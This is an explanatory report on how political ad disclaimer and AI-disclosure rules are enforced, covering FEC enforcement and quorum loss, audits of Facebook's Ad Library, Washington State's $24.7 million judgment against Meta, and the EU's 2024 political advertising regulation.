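GAO counted 1,164 alleged violations in the cases that the FEC closed in fiscal years 2012 to 2017. Disclaimers were among the ten most common categories. The largest category, reporting failures, had 315, so disclaimers had at most 315, or about 50 a year. The FEC may have dismissed some of these allegations, and they cannot give a compliance rate because nobody counted the ads that needed a disclaimer.

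The FEC's published totals do not separate penalties for missing disclaimers from other penalties. For cases of all kinds, the statistics of the FEC (2026) give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Settlements | Average penalty per settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 243 | 39 | $51,721 |
| 2023 | 116 | 32 | $31,035 |
| 2024 | 134 | 26 | $20,515 |
| 2025 | 148 | 25 | $41,820 |
| 2026 (first three months) | 0 | 0 | $0 |

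Over the ten fiscal years to 2025, the FEC closed 1,525 of these cases and settled 264 of them, about one in six. Penalties averaged about $38,500 per settlement, or roughly $1 million a year in total. The agency also has a separate process for minor cases, with lower penalties.

Even these averages may overstate the penalty for a missing disclaimer, because a single settlement can cover several violations. In a case the FEC announced in 2008, a group had used the name of Gary Trauner, a House candidate in Wyoming, in its own name although it was not his campaign. The group was charged with late registration, late reports and illegal contributions as well as inadequate disclaimers.

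### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC needs four members to act. It lost that quorum on 30 April 2025, after two Republican commissioners had resigned and President Trump had fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. A third Republican left in October 2025, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service explained that disclaimer law remained in force and the Department of Justice could still prosecute crimes. But without a quorum, the FEC could not enforce the law, make rules or hold hearings. When Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued the FEC for failing to act on a complaint, the agency responded in April 2026 by filing a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Later that month Broussard, who chairs the FEC, wrote in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that it should ideally have six commissioners but would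 accept four.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the Senate did not take up their nominations until after the November midterms. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* on 7 December that senators were likely to confirm them that evening. If they were confirmed, the FEC would have four members, two from each party, and every enforcement decision would need all four votes.

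The new commissioners would take on more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The loss of a quorum does not explain all of the backlog, which was 289 cases in May 2019, when the FEC had a quorum. But the deadline for some old violations did pass during the lapse. For any ad that ran without a disclaimer just before the November 2020 election, it passed in November 2025, when the FEC could not have voted to sue.

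The lapse does not show how many sponsors dropped their disclaimers. Many would have kept them because their lawyers insisted or because broadcasters, platforms and rivals might have noticed if they were missing. Michigan Values PAC included a disclaimer in the ad it ran against Bridget Brink during the lapse.

### Names that reveal nothing

A sponsor can follow the rule and still tell voters almost nothing about itself, because it chooses its own name. Koltai, of the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the 2026 midterms in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad told Utah voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress, because he had "fought back against MAGA". An ad in Texas called the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

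A super PAC named Think Big sponsored the Utah ad, and another, American Mission, sponsored the Texas ad. A viewer who saw both names could reasonably assume the groups were on opposite sides.

A viewer who looked up the sponsors' FEC filings would find that each had received $20 million from the same super PAC, Leading the Future. Its own filings list its donors. The super PAC and its network had raised $125 million from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Leading the Future opposes AI regulation that it considers a constraint on innovation, but neither ad mentioned AI.

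The opposing network has a similar structure. Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules, has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC to support Democratic candidates and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC to support Republicans. Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, so FEC filings may not identify the original source of the money, though Anthropic announced its own donation.

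Requiring each ad to name its sponsor's largest donor would not help much here. The notice on the Utah ad would add "Leading the Future", which is no more informative than "Think Big". A useful notice would have to name the people or companies that first gave the money, however many groups it passed through, as some reformers propose.

AI disclosures are harder to evade this way because legislators write the wording, so sponsors cannot make it vaguer. Sponsors who want to keep viewers uninformed have to omit the notice or make it hard to see.

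### Why there is no federal AI notice

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule making clear that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive deepfakes in campaign ads. The ban forbids candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Deepfakes are realistic synthetic media that show people saying or doing things they did not.

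In September 2024, the FEC declined to write a special rule for AI, concluding that it did not need one. It instead issued an interpretation stating that the ban applies whatever technology a person uses. Its chairman, Sean Cooksey, a Republican, had also argued that Congress had not given the FEC the power to regulate AI in campaigns more broadly.

The interpretation does not require a notice on any ad. This part of the ban covers only candidates and their agents, so it would not normally apply to an independent super PAC that fabricates a speech by a candidate.

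*State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, a 2025 article in a Vanderbilt law journal, argues that the FEC has the authority to require labels on deepfakes. But it also notes that *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, limits what agencies can do. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a labelling rule based on a ban on fraud would have been open to challenge, which gave the FEC some legal basis for its caution.

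In July 2024 the FCC, which regulates broadcasting, proposed requiring television and radio stations, along with cable and satellite providers, to ask buyers of political ads whether the ads contained AI-generated content. If a buyer said yes, the station or provider would have to announce it on air and record it in its public political file.

The proposal would not have covered online ads, and it relied on buyers to tell the truth. But it would have left a record of their answers with someone else, which AI disclosure otherwise lacks. In a dispute like the one over the Brink ad, the complainant could have checked what the PAC told the station.

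In a June 2024 letter, before the FCC had published its proposal, Cooksey claimed that the FEC had exclusive authority over the subject and urged the FCC not to proceed. Three months later the FEC declined to write a rule of its own. The FCC had split 3–2 along party lines on its proposal, and Brendan Carr, one of the Republicans who voted against it, became FCC chairman in January 2025. The FCC did not adopt the proposal, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* confirms that federal law still did not regulate AI in political ads in June 2026.

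Federal agencies can still punish some AI deception without a disclosure rule. The FCC fined the man behind a January 2024 robocall $6 million. The call used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, but the fine was for falsified caller ID, which is illegal whether or not a call uses AI.

AI notices were therefore left to the states, whose power over federal races is limited. Under FEC guidance, the notice of who authorized an ad does not have to comply with state disclaimer laws if the ad concerns only federal candidates. It is less clear whether federal law also overrides a state's AI notice, which tells viewers about the use of AI rather than who authorized the ad. The Brink ad was about a seat in Congress, so even a clear answer from Michigan on whether its AI rule covered the ad might not have settled whether the ad needed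 an AI notice.

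## Facebook's Ad Library and advertisers who do not declare

Facebook requires more disclosure than US federal law does. Since May 2018 it has required a "Paid for by" line on any ad about a candidate, an election or a contested social issue, including the online attack ads from nonprofits that federal law does not cover. Facebook also keeps these ads in its public Ad Library.

Facebook relies on advertisers to declare which of their ads are political. When they don't, Facebook has to find the ads itself. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, tested how well it did this using 33.8 million ads from 2020 and 2021. Facebook caught about one in twenty of the undeclared ads that openly political pages ran.

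Google and Meta have since built their AI disclosure rules for political ads on the same design.

### How a political ad enters the archive

An advertiser must first confirm their identity and location. In 2018, Americans did this by sending Facebook an image of a driver's license and the last four digits of a Social Security number. The advertiser then writes a disclaimer, the name that follows "Paid for by". They must also mark each ad as political and attach the disclaimer. Facebook shows the name with the ad and keeps both in the library for seven years, along with rough ranges for the ad's cost and how often people saw it.

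An undeclared ad goes through the same mostly automated review as an ad for shoes. What the public can learn about it depends on when Facebook notices that it is political:

- If Facebook notices before the ad runs, it blocks the ad and publishes nothing about it.
- If Facebook notices later, it stops the ad and archives it with a note that it ran without a disclaimer. The public never learns who paid.
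- If Facebook never notices, the ad drops out of the library as soon as it stops running.

Anyone who wants to count the ads that Facebook missed therefore has to copy them while they are still running.

### Checking the buyer but not the name

The identity check showed Facebook who was buying an ad, but in 2018 the buyer could name almost anyone as the sponsor. For VICE News' *We posed as 100 senators to run ads on Facebook* (2018), reporters used ten empty pages, with names such as "Ninja Turtles PAC", to apply to run ads "paid for by" each of the 100 sitting US senators. Facebook approved all 100 names, typically within minutes, though it rejected Mark Zuckerberg in the same test. The week before, it had approved Mike Pence and the Islamic State group as sponsors but rejected Hillary Clinton.

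The reporters never bought the ads, so the test does not show whether Facebook would have caught them once they ran. Facebook admitted that it should not have approved the senators' names.

False names seem to have been less common in practice than the test might suggest. In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy (2020) analysed about 3.7 million ads from the archive's first year and had three experts label 330 disclaimers. About 77 percent followed Facebook's rules, and another 20 percent departed from them only by including extra information, such as an address. Two percent used acronyms that hid the payer, and 1 percent made no real attempt to name one. But the experts judged the form of the names, so a plausible false name would have passed.

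The researchers looked for pages that ran nearly identical ads and found some payer names that were probably false. They identified 16 groups of pages that posed as separate communities and together spent $3.8 million. One group had 23 pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots". Each page named itself as the payer, which hid that they were running one campaign. Outsiders could spot this only because the archive had put the ads in one place.

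Edelson and colleagues recommended that Facebook write disclaimers itself from verified information, and they reported that it had begun vetting the names. Verification would make it harder to impersonate a senator, though it would not help a voter who sees an accurate but uninformative name like Think Big.

Of the pages with archived political ads, 54.6 percent never supplied a disclaimer naming who paid. Those pages accounted for only 2.4 percent of the spending, and some of them were probably not political. Advertisers, including those that declared only some of their ads, spent at least $37 million on ads without a disclaimer, about 6 percent of the total. The undeclared ads counted here are only those that Facebook caught, because Edelson and colleagues could not count the ones it missed.

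### Finding the ads that Facebook missed

Le Pochat and colleagues solved this problem by copying ads from the library's website. Facebook's tool for bulk downloads returned only ads already identified as political, but the website listed every active ad. From July 2020 to February 2021, the researchers tried each day to copy all active ads from every page that had recently run a political ad. They collected ads from 215,030 pages. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, they checked whether Facebook had marked it as political.

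They then had to decide which of the undeclared ads were political. Facebook's rules require candidates, parties and other political actors to declare every ad they run, so the researchers only had to identify the political pages. Judging millions of ads one by one would have been impossible, and critics could have disputed the judgements.

The researchers matched pages to lists of US political committees, FEC registration numbers, Brazil's register of candidates and parties, and lists of political pages from CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook owned. They also used pages whose owners had chosen Facebook categories such as "Politician" or "Political Party". Among the pages matched through the American committee lists, one researcher checked those with missed ads by hand and removed any that did not belong to political actors. The researcher also checked 50 random American pages from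 the self-chosen categories and found that all were political.

Any undeclared ad from one of these pages broke Facebook's rules, and the researchers counted 116,963 that Facebook had not caught. Some of these ads would not worry many voters. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad for a sale at Elizabeth Warren's campaign shop. It also includes one from Vlaams Belang, a Flemish nationalist party, that opposed a mosque and asked people to "like" the ad if they agreed.

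To measure false alarms, three of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had caught. They agreed that 166 of them (55 percent) were not political under Facebook's own definition. One false alarm among the published examples is an ad from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas. The researchers applied the 55 percent rate to all 72,678 ads that Facebook had caught worldwide, which gave these totals:

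| Undeclared ads | Number |
|---|---|
| Caught by Facebook and counted as political | 32,487 |
| Caught by Facebook but not political | 40,191 |
| Political but missed | 116,963 |

Facebook's precision was therefore 32,487 / (32,487 + 40,191), or 45 percent, and its recall was 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963), or 22 percent.

Both figures are probably too high. The total of 32,487 ads includes an estimate for the ads that the researchers could not agree on, which made up 23 percent of the sample. Counting only the ads they agreed were political lowers precision to 22 percent and recall to about 12 percent.

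The recall figure is also too high because it includes missed ads only from openly political pages but caught ads from all pages. Charities and advocacy groups must declare ads about contested social issues too, and their ads are harder to classify. Le Pochat and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Vera Sosnovik and Oana Goga in which advertisers left 4 percent of "strong political" ads undeclared, but 26 percent of marginally political ones.

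However, the audit covers only ads that passed Facebook's first review, so its recall figure measures how well Facebook later caught ads the review had missed. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the United States between March 2020 and Election Day, all from advertisers who had not completed the identity check. Outsiders can't tell how many were political or how many were repeated attempts to run the same ad.

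### Why the United States did better

Among pages that had put themselves in a political category, Facebook missed 0.85 percent of political ads in the United States and as many as 45 percent in Malaysia, the worst country. These percentages are shares of all political ads on those pages, including those that advertisers declared, so a low rate can mean either that Facebook is good at finding undeclared ads or that there are few to find.

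The numbers for all political pages show that it was the second:

| | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared ads from political pages | 11,356 | 122,973 |
| Caught by Facebook | 416 (3.7%) | 6,010 (4.9%) |
| Missed by Facebook | 10,940 | 116,963 |
| Missed, as a share of all political ads on these pages | 0.96% | 4.5% |

Facebook caught a slightly smaller share of undeclared ads in the United States than worldwide. It still missed only a small share of all American political ads, because political pages there had declared about 99 percent of theirs.

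Professional campaigns declared their ads most reliably. Among committees that had given Facebook an FEC number or appeared on lists of major spenders, Facebook missed at most 0.17 percent of ads. The rate rose when the researchers added lists that included local candidates. National parties also complied better than local ones in the British imprint audit.

Experience with Facebook's system may have helped in the United States, the first country to have it, but it can't be the whole explanation. Argentina had been in the system since September 2019, and Facebook still missed 34 percent of the political ads there, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*.

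Some advertisers may not have realized that they had to declare their ads to Facebook as well as to voters. In the Brazilian sample described in *Facebook Ads Monitor*, a small fraction of advertisers put the disclaimer required by Brazilian election law on their ads but never declared the ads to Facebook, so they were missing from the library.

### Declaring until it costs something

High declaration rates may also depend on how little advertisers lose by declaring. Facebook banned political ads in the United States from the day after the November 2020 election until the following March, with an exception for Georgia's runoff elections. Before the ban, advertisers who declared an ad only had to name who paid for it, but during the ban they could not run it.

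The 1,018 pages that had declared all their political ads before the election ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. Le Pochat and colleagues considered these ads very likely to be political, though they did not review each one, and some may have been for ordinary products. They also examined five pages that had declared nearly all their ads before the election and then stopped declaring them. These pages sold shirts with political messages or campaigned on civil rights and the environment. Facebook took down only 3 percent of the ads they ran after the election.

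Getting caught also had few consequences. Facebook caught undeclared ads on 13,900 pages during the study, and 458 of those pages (3.3 percent) later disappeared, compared with 7.2 percent of all pages in the study. The 75 pages with the most caught ads all kept advertising. Only 22 of them declared a larger share of their ads after being caught, and for 12 of these the share soon fell again.

Facebook stopped half of the ads it caught within about two days of their first appearance, but users had seen the caught ads at least 2.1 billion times. In another 49,263 cases, Facebook seems to have identified the ad as political only after it had finished running. Archiving these ads helped researchers, but it came too late to inform the people who had seen them.

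### What researchers have lost

Outsiders now have fewer ways to check Facebook's work. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including Edelson and McCoy, who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers shared the ads they saw. Facebook said the tool broke its data collection rules. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had supplied some of the audit's lists of political pages. Le Pochat and colleagues acknowledged that Facebook's terms might also prohibit the automated copying their study depended on.

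Researchers can still study ads that Facebook knows to be political. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used data on the sponsors, spending and views of more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament election. Since May 2022, Meta has also published data on the audiences that political advertisers chose. These data help researchers study advertisers who follow the rules, but they don't cover undeclared ads that Facebook missed.

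Ads can also disappear from the archive. Edelson and colleagues found some missing, and Facebook restored 46,210 of them after the researchers complained. Facebook had deliberately removed others, including some that advertisers insisted were not political. Of 300 removed ads that one researcher reviewed, 79 percent did not seem to belong in the archive, but some of the rest came from candidates.

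*Threads*, a guide by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, reports that Facebook's Ad Library now keeps ads of every kind for a year in the European Union and the UK, so an undeclared political ad there no longer disappears as soon as it ends. In Brazil, people can still see most ordinary ads only while they are running.

### What later audits found

Meta's basic method does not seem to have changed much. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, describes a mix of self-declaration, automated review and manual checks, with monthly reviews that sometimes reclassify ads.

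The limited evidence suggests that Meta misses most undeclared political ads. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems fail to detect 92.3 percent of them in the EU. Le Pochat and colleagues' equivalent figure for political pages worldwide was 95.1 percent. The studies may have defined political ads differently, so the lower EU figure is not good evidence that Meta's detection has improved.

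Facebook still misses some copies of ads it has already caught. In 2020, Edelson and colleagues pointed out that Facebook judged each ad separately and urged it to look for copies whenever it caught one. Four years later, ProPublica found eight deceptive networks that had placed more than 160,000 election and social issue ads on over 340 Facebook pages. Meta removed some of the ads but missed others that were similar or identical, according to beSpacific's *Exploiting Meta's Weaknesses, Deceptive Political Ads Thrived on Facebook and Instagram*, which reproduces the investigation's highlights.

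Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, before new EU rules took effect. Hungary's election in April 2026 tested that ban. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*, followed four Facebook pages whose operators they could not identify. The pages ran 662 ads with AI-generated videos in a single constituency with about 76,000 voters.

One of the pages was called Kutyakalandok, or "Dog Adventures". It ran 121 ads for five cartoon-style videos that promoted a candidate from a tiny party and criticized the main opposition party's candidate. Meta classified all 121 as political. But in 111 of the 116 cases (96 percent) where an ad ended, another ad with the same video started that day or the next. At one point, 17 ads for the same video were running. The campaign ran almost without a break for 50 days.

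The 96 percent figure is better evidence that the page's operators persisted than that they evaded enforcement, because the library does not always show whether Meta removed an ad or the ad expired. Still, the operators could stay online without any technical skill, just by repeatedly uploading the same videos.

Google did worse on a small test. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, reported to Google 15 ads that were substantially identical to ones Meta had already removed. The company removed none of them and did not reply in writing.

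Meta's response time in Hungary averaged less than a day, and one to two hours on election day. That is a real improvement on cases where ads ran for their full length before Facebook noticed them. But the researchers started from pages they had already found, so their study does not measure recall, the share of undeclared political ads that Meta caught. Political Capital's *The Houdini Ads* (2025) does not measure it either. It describes pro-government advertisers who seemed to be designing ads to get past Google's and Meta's filters, and shows that some ads got through, but not what share.

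### The AI question

Google was the first of the two companies to require AI disclosure in political ads. From November 2023, it required verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that realistically depicted people or events. In 2024 it added a box for advertisers to tick when an ad contained altered or synthetic content, and began generating the notice itself for some ad formats. Google said it would give advertisers who broke the rule at least seven days' warning before suspending their accounts.

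Meta's rule took effect in January 2024. It covers political and social issue ads with realistic images, video or audio digitally created or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. It also covers ads that show realistic people who do not exist or realistic events that did not happen. Minor edits such as cropping and colour correction are exempt. Meta said it would reject ads that lacked a required disclosure and might penalize advertisers who repeatedly failed to disclose, but did not specify the penalties.

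Meta's rule is broader than Michigan's law in that it covers digital creation or alteration by any method, including AI. If Michigan Values PAC had run the ad with the Brink folder scene on Facebook, it could not have avoided the rule by arguing that the scene was faked with ordinary editing software. But Meta would still have had to rely on the PAC to admit that the scene was fake.

The weaknesses of the political declaration also affect the AI rules. Meta asks advertisers about digital alteration only when an ad concerns politics or social issues, so an advertiser who hides that an ad is political can avoid the AI question too.

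Even when an advertiser declares an ad as political, it is harder to check whether they have correctly disclosed the use of AI. Le Pochat and colleagues could treat every ad from a party's page as political without looking at it, but the same page may contain both AI-generated ads and ordinary ones, so an auditor has to examine each ad.

### The missing column

Meta and Google know which political advertisers have declared AI use, but researchers cannot easily get this information. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, describe trying to build an archive of AI use in American campaigns. The spreadsheet of political ads they could download from Facebook had no column for AI, so they had to look through ads in Meta's and Google's libraries by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created".

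They also asked political consultants and the public to submit examples, but the consultants sent very few. The archive ended up with 71 examples from all sources. This number is a poor measure of how common AI was in the 2024 campaign.

The Hungarian researchers had even less information, because Meta's library did not show whether an ad had carried an AI label when users saw it. They could not check whether Meta had applied its own labels to the videos.

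In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detection software on material from candidates' websites, emails and X accounts rather than on the ad libraries. They note that earlier studies of the libraries had small samples because researchers could not automatically search them for digitally altered material. Their results show how campaigns use AI in material they publish themselves, but not whether advertisers answer the platforms' questions honestly.

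In the earlier example of 1,000 ads, 200 of which needed an AI notice, a column for AI would immediately identify the 80 that had one. Auditors would still have to find the 120 undisclosed AI ads among the remaining 920, but a random sample of 300 would contain about 39 of them, enough for a rough estimate of the compliance rate.

The estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the auditors could recognize AI content. If their detection software wrongly flagged 5 percent of the ads that needed no notice, it would add about 13 false alarms to the 39 real cases. Researchers would have to measure that error rate and correct for it. They can already download many of the images and videos from Meta's library to test, but they still have to look up by hand what the advertiser declared.

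## Washington State and the European Union: when duties fall on platforms

In most places Meta, which owns Facebook, decides for itself what its Ad Library shows. Washington State and the European Union have passed laws specifying what platforms must record and publish about political ads. Meta and Google responded to both laws by announcing they would stop selling political ads there, but the ads kept appearing. A Washington court fined Meta about $24.7 million for failing to provide full records of hundreds of them.

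### Washington's open records

Washington voters adopted the state's campaign disclosure law by ballot initiative in 1972. The law requires anyone who sells political advertising to keep records that the public can inspect. According to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026), this duty applies to small print shops as well as to the world's largest companies. In 2018 the commission, which regulates the state's campaign finance, updated its rules to specify that digital platforms count as sellers.

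The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes what a platform must record. The record includes a copy of the ad, the sponsor's name and address, the exact cost, when and how the sponsor paid, and the number of times the ad appeared. If the platform collects the information, the record also includes the age, gender, location and similar traits of the people the ad targeted and reached. The platform must enter a new ad within 24 hours and keep the record for at least five years. It can publish the records online or provide them on request.

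Facebook's Ad Library contains much of this information, but it leaves out exact costs and view counts, the sponsor's street address, the payment dates and method, and the precise audience.

In June 2018 the state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, sued Facebook and Google for not keeping the required records. Candidates and committees had reported paying Facebook about $3.4 million and Google about $1.5 million over the previous decade, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office. Both companies settled that December. Google paid $217,000 and Facebook $238,500, including the state's legal costs.

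Both companies announced that they would no longer accept ads for Washington's state and local elections, although neither settlement required them to stop selling political ads.

### Why the ads kept appearing

Ferguson sued Facebook again in April 2020. The Washington Attorney General's Office said at least 171 state political committees had paid the company at least $525,000 for ads since November 2018, a few weeks before its ban began. Courthouse News reported that Google also received such payments after its own ban, with 57 candidates and committees disclosing 188 payments to its advertising networks, worth more than $460,000.

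Meta's lawyers blamed its self-service system, in which advertisers create and pay for their ads through an online portal. Meta uses software and human reviewers to block Washington political ads, but the lawyers acknowledged that some got through.

Like Facebook's temporary ban after the November 2020 election, the Washington ban also gave advertisers a reason not to declare their ads.

But many of these advertisers had reported their payments to Google in campaign finance filings, which is how the state learned of them. Google could have checked its customers against the names in such reports, much as Le Pochat and colleagues matched Facebook pages to public lists of committees. Sponsors who file no reports are harder to find, and the state argued in its lawsuit against Google that they had probably bought ads too.

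Google told the regulator five times that it did not have information such as the payer's name or the date of payment. In June 2021, Google paid $423,659.76 to settle the second lawsuit, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office. Gutman (2021) reported that Google agreed it had not complied with the law but still disputed whether the law applied to it.

### How 12 requests became 822 violations

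Meta fought its second case, in which the evidence came from three people who had asked the company for records. Eli Sanders, a journalist, asked in February 2019 about ads in Seattle city council races and a ballot measure, and Tallman Trask made a similar request that July. In July 2021 Sanders asked about every Washington political ad Meta had hosted since the start of the year. Zach Wurtz made nine requests, the last of them for every political ad shown in the state since 2016. Meta did not dispute that its responses broke the disclosure law.

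The trial judge found that 254 ads matched the 2019 requests from Sanders and Trask and 157 matched Sanders's 2021 request, for a total of 411. Wurtz's last request covered at least 1,600 ads, including these 411. For that request, the judge counted only those 411 again, which brought the total to 822 violations.

The law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and the judge could triple it if the violations were intentional. In October 2022 the judge found that they were and imposed the maximum:

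822 × $10,000 × 3 = $24,660,000

The judge also tripled the state's legal costs, to about $10.5 million, bringing the total to about $35.2 million. Interest on the penalty runs at 12 percent a year, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office.

The total depended heavily on how the judge defined a violation. Meta argued that each request it failed to answer properly was one violation, which would have made the tripled penalty $360,000. Counting each ad as one violation would have made it $12.33 million.

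Each of these figures except Meta's is far higher than the price of the ads. Facebook confirmed selling 269 of the ads that Sanders and Trask reported, for about $20,000 in total, or $74 each. The penalty comes to $60,000 for each of the 411 ads. The total penalty is also more than 600 times the average FEC settlement over the ten fiscal years to 2025.

### A fine without a majority

An appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024, and the Washington Supreme Court did so in June 2026. Its nine justices split into three groups of three:

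| Justices | Can the state hold Meta liable? | Was 822 the right count? | Was the penalty excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitener, Stephens, Yu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mungia, González, Montoya-Lewis | Yes | No, it should count each ad once | No |
| Gordon McCloud, Johnson, Madsen | Not without more fact-finding | Yes | Yes |

The state won six votes on each question, but only three justices would have upheld the penalty. Three others wanted a lower count, and the remaining three thought the total was unconstitutional. Because there was no majority for or against the penalty, it stood.

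The justices also disagreed about how hard it would be for Meta to comply. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000. Meta's expert said compliance would be more complicated and would need ongoing human review, but did not estimate the cost. Meta conceded at the hearing that it could comply. The three dissenting justices thought the dispute over costs needed a trial.

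Meta gave no figure, which weakens its argument. Facebook took at least $525,000 from Washington committees in about 17 months when it was mostly supposed to be refusing their ads, so a one-off cost of $200,000 would probably not have made the business unprofitable. The risk of fines is a better reason to leave, because if an ad sells for $74, one $10,000 penalty exceeds the revenue from 135 ads.

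But leaving did not remove that risk. Meta hosted at least 157 of the 411 ads in 2021, two years after it banned such ads.

Meta also argued that Washington could have limited the duty to ads that buyers identify as political. The three justices who supported the judgment in full rejected this because mislabelled ads would then go unreported. The audits of Facebook's Ad Library support their concern, since Facebook missed most of the ads that political pages failed to declare.

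On 13 November 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the law makes it "financially irrational" for platforms to carry political ads, and cites a federal appeals court's ruling against a similar law in Maryland. It also points out that only three people asked Meta for records between 2018 and 2021.

The number of requests is a poor measure of the law's value, because one journalist can pass the information on to thousands of readers. Demand was probably low because many people could already find what they wanted in the Ad Library. Still, the low demand suggests that the public cares much less about exact costs and street addresses than about the archive itself.

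### What the EU regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads that reach people in the EU, wherever the sponsor or seller is based.

The EU regulation treats a message as political advertising if it comes from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or an elected official, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity do not count.

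The EU rule is broader than the British rule on paid ads. The Electoral Commission gives the example of an ad that predicts good effects from executions, which needs no imprint in Britain. A similar ad could count as political in the EU if its sponsor designed it to change the law.

The regulation gives platforms no advertising duties for posts they host free of charge. However, a party that pays an influencer to promote it is buying political advertising.

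The duties start with the sponsor and follow the ad to its publisher. Suppose a party hires an agency, which buys space on a news website:

1. The agency asks the party to declare whether the ad is political. The party must answer truthfully.
2. The party identifies itself, any organization that ultimately controls it, and the election the ad concerns.
3. The agency records this information, what it charged, and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. It keeps the record for seven years and passes the information to the website.
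4. The website labels the ad, publishes a longer notice about it and sends both to a public archive.

This system still relies on self-declaration, but it leaves records with several companies. If a declaration is obviously wrong, the agency must ask the party to correct it. If the website learns that its information is incomplete or inaccurate and cannot quickly fix it, the website must take the ad down.

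The label must identify the ad as political, name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and state whether the publisher used targeting. It must also stay attached when others share the ad. British imprints placed in the text above a picture do not meet this last requirement.

The longer notice must include the amount paid, the source of the money and, where possible, the number of views. It must also name whoever paid for the ad, if not the sponsor or its controller. For a sponsor like the American super PAC Think Big, the EU rule would require the notice to name a controlling organization, but a group that only donates money would not necessarily count as one.

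The European Commission, the EU's executive, must run a public repository of all online political ads. The largest platforms must keep their own archives and connect them to it, while smaller publishers have 72 hours to submit an ad. The ads stay available for seven years. A platform that takes an ad down for breaking its rules must still publish the information about the ad. The Commission lists a site for the repository among its online portals.

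The regulation also lets platforms use personal data to target political ads online, or to optimize who sees them, only if they collected the data from the person concerned and got that person's separate, explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They cannot profile people using sensitive data such as their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. They also cannot use personal data to show political ads to people they know are at least a year below voting age.

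The maximum fine for most breaches is 6 percent of a company's annual income or worldwide turnover. EU data protection law sets the maximum fines for breaches of the targeting rules. National authorities enforce the regulation, and the country where a company has its main base takes the lead, which for Meta and Google is Ireland. A Hungarian regulator that suspects a breach must refer it to the Irish authority, which has up to a month to report what it intends to do, and a campaign could be over by then.

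The regulation also bars most foreign sponsors from buying ads about an election in the three months before it.

### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced its withdrawal from political advertising in the EU in November 2024, almost a year before the rules applied. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) gives the company's reasons. Google said the definition of political advertising was so broad that it could not reliably identify all the ads covered, and that there was no reliable source of data on every local, regional and national election in 27 countries. It also expected key technical guidance only months before the deadline. Google had already stopped running political ads in France, Canada and Brazil after new rules there.

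Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop running political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU, and it did so on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery. The company said it could either sell a product that did not work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, or stop selling the ads.

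Google was right about the timing. The European Commission published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. The Commission has also set up an expert group of companies in the political advertising business to collect feedback on how the rules work.

Google's complaint about identifying ads is a weaker reason to leave, because a company that bans political ads still has to recognize them, and must do so without the declarations honest advertisers would have made. If an undeclared political ad gets through, nothing in the regulation's definition excuses the platform because its policy banned the ad. The sponsor is responsible for the false declaration, but the platform has to act once it knows.

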